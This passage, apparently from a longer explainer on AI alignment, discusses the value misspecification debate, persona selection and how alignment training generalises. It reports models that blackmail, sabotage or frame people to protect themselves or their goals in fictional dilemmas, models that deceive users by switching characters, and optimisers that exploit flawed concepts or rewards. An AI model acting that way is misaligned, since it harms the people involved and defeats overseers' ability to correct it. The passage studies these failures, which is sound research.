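For this to work, the data have to be good enough to favour "grasp the ball" over unrelated goals, but too noisy or sparse to favour "look as if you are grasping the ball". Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. The argument also implies, oddly, that collecting more ratings could make the outcome worse, by teaching the model exactly what the raters miss.

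He gave this second step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the first succeeded, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. He most expected it to fail because developers would try many systems and keep the ones that looked aligned, which selects for looking aligned rather than being aligned. If the path did work, the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and he thought it could then help design its successors without each generation magnifying the errors of the last.

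### The value misspecification debate

GPT-4 made the first step look more plausible. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, more optimistic. They had often described how hard it is to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building but doesn't specify that she should survive unharmed, and a genie throws her out of it.

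MIRI had said it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that people can query to find out how good an outcome is. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually does what its users mean, and Barnett expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, which would supply such a function. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AIs to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

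Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to predict human judgements easily. He said the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes this harder. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. An older MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates the difference between understanding a goal and sharing it by noting that people can understand that sex evolved for reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraception.

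Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was replying to. He accepted another commenter's summary as reasonably accurate. In that summary, MIRI's point is that complicated values are a small target, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. Barnett's point is that the target is now easy to describe, because a program can ask GPT what is good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is an equally short description, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. But a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and share its knowledge of the situation.

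I find the most useful reply to be one about relative simplicity.

 

Training tends to favour whichever goal is simplest to specify, given what the model already knows. One way to write this is

$$p(g) \propto 2^{-K(g \mid M)}$$

where $K(g \mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to specify goal $g$ to a system that already has world model $M$. Suppose human values take 1,000 bits to specify and some rival goal that fits the training data takes 980 (the numbers are made up). A better world model might cut these to 50 and 30. Human values are then far easier to describe, but the rival is still 2²⁰ times, or about a million times, more probable. Better knowledge of people helps only if it closes the gap. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, so the reply shows that Barnett's evidence is insufficient without showing that the rival goals win.

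Another commenter questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. This is a fair challenge to MIRI's side, because we can't tell what mechanisms a network contains just from knowing that it was trained on a predictive loss.

### Four meanings of "human values"

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the phrase "human values". Barnett means roughly the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky has also written about what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett treats this as an aspiration rather than a minimum standard. Yudkowsky has written that his pessimism doesn't depend on such a high standard, since he doubts that current techniques would even stop a powerful AI from killing everyone.

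A predictor could represent either of these, or two other things that are easy to mistake for them. Suppose Ines buys cigarettes most evenings and tells her doctor she wants to quit.

| What the representation captures | What it contains for Ines | What an assistant acting on it might do |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | She buys a packet most evenings | Order more before she runs out |
| What they say they want | She wants to quit | Refuse to order any |
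| What they would want on reflection | Perhaps to stop, except for one with her sister at New Year | Help her to stop, and leave New Year alone |
| What a stereotyped character wants | A film detective's next cigarette, or a leaflet's desperate wish to be free of them | Treat her as whichever character the text resembles |

Next-token training rewards a model for learning most of this table. The model needs Ines's habits to predict what she does after work, and her stated wishes to predict what she tells the doctor. It needs the stereotypes to predict fiction and advertising, which make up much of its training data. Her reflective wishes affect the text much less. They might show up in a memoir by someone who quit, but Ines may never do the thinking that would reveal them, and then no text depends on what she would have concluded.

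These meanings also coincide in most stories, because most characters do roughly what they say they want. A probe for "what Ines wants" could therefore score well whichever meaning it detects. Even a perfect record of her behaviour wouldn't determine which cigarettes are mistakes, for the same reasons that a reward function can't be identified from behaviour alone.

### Asking a base model

The simplest way to use a predictor's knowledge is to prompt for it. A base model only continues text, so the developer has to write a document whose likely continuation is a good answer. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and others did this in 2021 by starting the document with fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful. The model could then serve as a rudimentary assistant without any change to its weights.

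The model's answer is a prediction of what some writer would say. If the document looks like a nurse's advice column, the model will probably tell Ines to quit, and if it looks like a forum for cigar lovers, the model may recommend a brand of cigar. Prompts that changed the apparent author also changed how truthful GPT-3's answers were. Barnett's evidence came from GPT-4, whose developers had already trained it to answer in a certain way. That evidence therefore doesn't show that a base model would be as easy to consult.

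The model may also continue the request as if it were part of a different kind of document. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook. Opus 4.6 is a post-trained model, but outside the chat format its continuations mostly resemble those of a base model.

In another example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example of a bad goal in stories about AI. The opening strongly suggested a secret goal, so the completion is not evidence that Claude had one. But it shows how a question about an AI's goals can elicit the goals of a stereotyped character.

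### Steering a representation of what is good

A developer could instead look for a representation of human values inside the network and connect it to whatever chooses the AI's actions. Steering already works for narrow goals. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, steered their grid network to colours they chose. It also works for character traits. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and others, which found features that were active on text in which people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding these features to a model's activations made its Assistant behave the same way.

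Neither result comes close to steering a model by human values. The grid researchers had labels for every subgoal, but nobody has such labels for what people would want on reflection. A trait such as sarcasm affects how a character behaves but doesn't rank outcomes. Amplifying a feature for kindness might make the Assistant speak gently to Ines without helping it decide whether to order her cigarettes.

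Wentworth thought that finding the representation would come close to solving alignment for that one AI, but the basic obstacle he saw was that researchers don't know what kind of object they are looking for. It might be a score for outcomes, a set of rules or a way of changing one's mind, and they might not recognise the right one if they found it. The representation could also be about the wrong person. A feature for what Ines wants helps the network predict what she will do, and strengthening it may only make the network predict that she will try harder to get what she wants.

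### Simulators and the persona selection model

Most developers take a third route and post-train the model until it behaves like a good assistant. How this affects the model's goals depends on what a language model is. On the simulator view, which Marks and colleagues trace to Andreas, janus (a pseudonymous writer) and others, a base model is like a simulation engine. It can produce characters who pursue goals, but it has no stake in those goals itself.

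The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this to post-trained models, which on this account still mainly predict one character, the Assistant. A strict version treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a character and the Assistant gives output $y$ in context $x$, then

$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

This is the same Bayesian updating that an ideal predictor applies to a walker's goal.

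Suppose there is initially a 90% chance that the Assistant is a competent, ethical programmer, a 9% chance that it is a careless one and a 1% chance that it is a malicious one (all the numbers here are made up). Without being asked, these three kinds of programmer put a security hole in their code 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. One example of insecure code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 48%, and a second raises it to 92%. If the user had asked for insecure code as an exercise, all three might have written it, so the example would be weak evidence about which kind of programmer the Assistant is.

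Real models show a similar pattern. Betley and others found that training a model to write insecure code also made it express wishes to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Berglund and others trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no examples of such answers.

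A network could link insecure code to threats either by inferring a character or through a general feature for bad behaviour. Wang and others found that one feature strongly controlled this effect in GPT-4o, and that the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This fits the persona account better, although the feature may encode only "morally questionable".

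### What else might have goals

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how complete their account is. These views differ on what, besides the Assistant, might be steering the system's behaviour.

| View | What might pursue goals besides the Assistant | Whether knowing the Assistant's character is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, since the network only runs the simulation | Yes |
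| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to use | No |
| Actor | Another character, who is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | The plot, or its implied author | No |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with goals that may be nothing like a person's | No |

In this picture, the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wears the Assistant as a mask. The router, which switches between characters, may be easier to produce by accident. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users, but a test for dishonest characters would not detect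 this because neither character is dishonest.

One experiment counts against the idea that post-trained models are still pure predictors. Researchers wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads, and ask it to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. They then had the model continue the message from the point where the user announces the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model usually gave heads and tails about 50% each.

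So post-training changed the model's predictions about a coin, in text that the Assistant isn't writing. The network may have acquired its own preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out well for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing observations strongly favour any of the views. But they expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character, since networks trained from scratch by reward can learn to play chess and Go without drawing on human characters.

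### How far alignment training carries over

If post-training selects a character, a few well-chosen examples might improve behaviour in situations they don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

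The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller dataset did equally well, even though its examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the AI only giving advice. That dataset also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

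The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The reasons given in the answers may therefore be what carries over, though the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs. In one of the dilemmas, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. This supports the hopeful argument in one respect,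 because changing what a model expects of a character changed what it did. But it also means that an AI may start with the values of a stereotyped character, and many of those stereotypes come from science fiction.

The same experiments showed a gap between knowing values and having them. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model's answers about itself are imperfect evidence of its values, but a model that had fully adopted Claude's character should presumably answer both questions the same way.

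Later results are mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents designed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the team did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training by reward.

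These findings are compatible. A problem that already has a benchmark is easier to fix than a model's whole character, and one more deception benchmark resembles the training data much more than a situation nobody anticipated does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

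### When an AI optimises the concept

A concept of what people want can be accurate enough for prediction and still fail when an AI searches for whatever satisfies it best. Suppose a model has learned to recognise when a patient like Ines is doing well. In its training data, patients who say they have quit smoking and whose homes don't smell of smoke have usually quit. The model can predict nearly all of this text without distinguishing "Ines has quit" from "Ines appears to have quit". An AI that searches for plans that activate the concept as strongly as possible may find one in which she hides her cigarettes.

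Ordinary errors do limited damage. Suppose a plan's true value is $V$ and the model's estimate is $V + e$, where $V$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an AI picks the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000, the estimate will be about 4.6 on average and the true value about 2.3. The AI overestimates the plan's value, but the plan is still very good.

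Now suppose that an error in the concept adds 10 to the estimated value of one plan in a thousand, but nothing to its true value. With 10 plans to choose from, the AI rarely encounters such a plan, and the average true value of its choice is 1.1. With 100 plans, the average rises to 1.6. With 1,000, it falls to about 1.0, because the AI encounters at least one misleading plan 63% of the time and nearly always picks one when it does. The drop is steeper if those plans are harmful rather than mediocre.

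Pretraining does little to remove such errors. Hardly any text describes plans that someone chose because they would fool a language model, so correcting the concept for such plans would barely reduce the training loss.

Selecting a character avoids some of this. A model that predicts what a conscientious nurse would do for Ines uses its concept of a good outcome much as it did in pretraining, and nurses don't usually search thousands of plans for the one that scores highest. Training by reward reintroduces that search, because it tries many answers and reinforces those that score best. Kutasov and colleagues wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training environments that encourage such exploitation.
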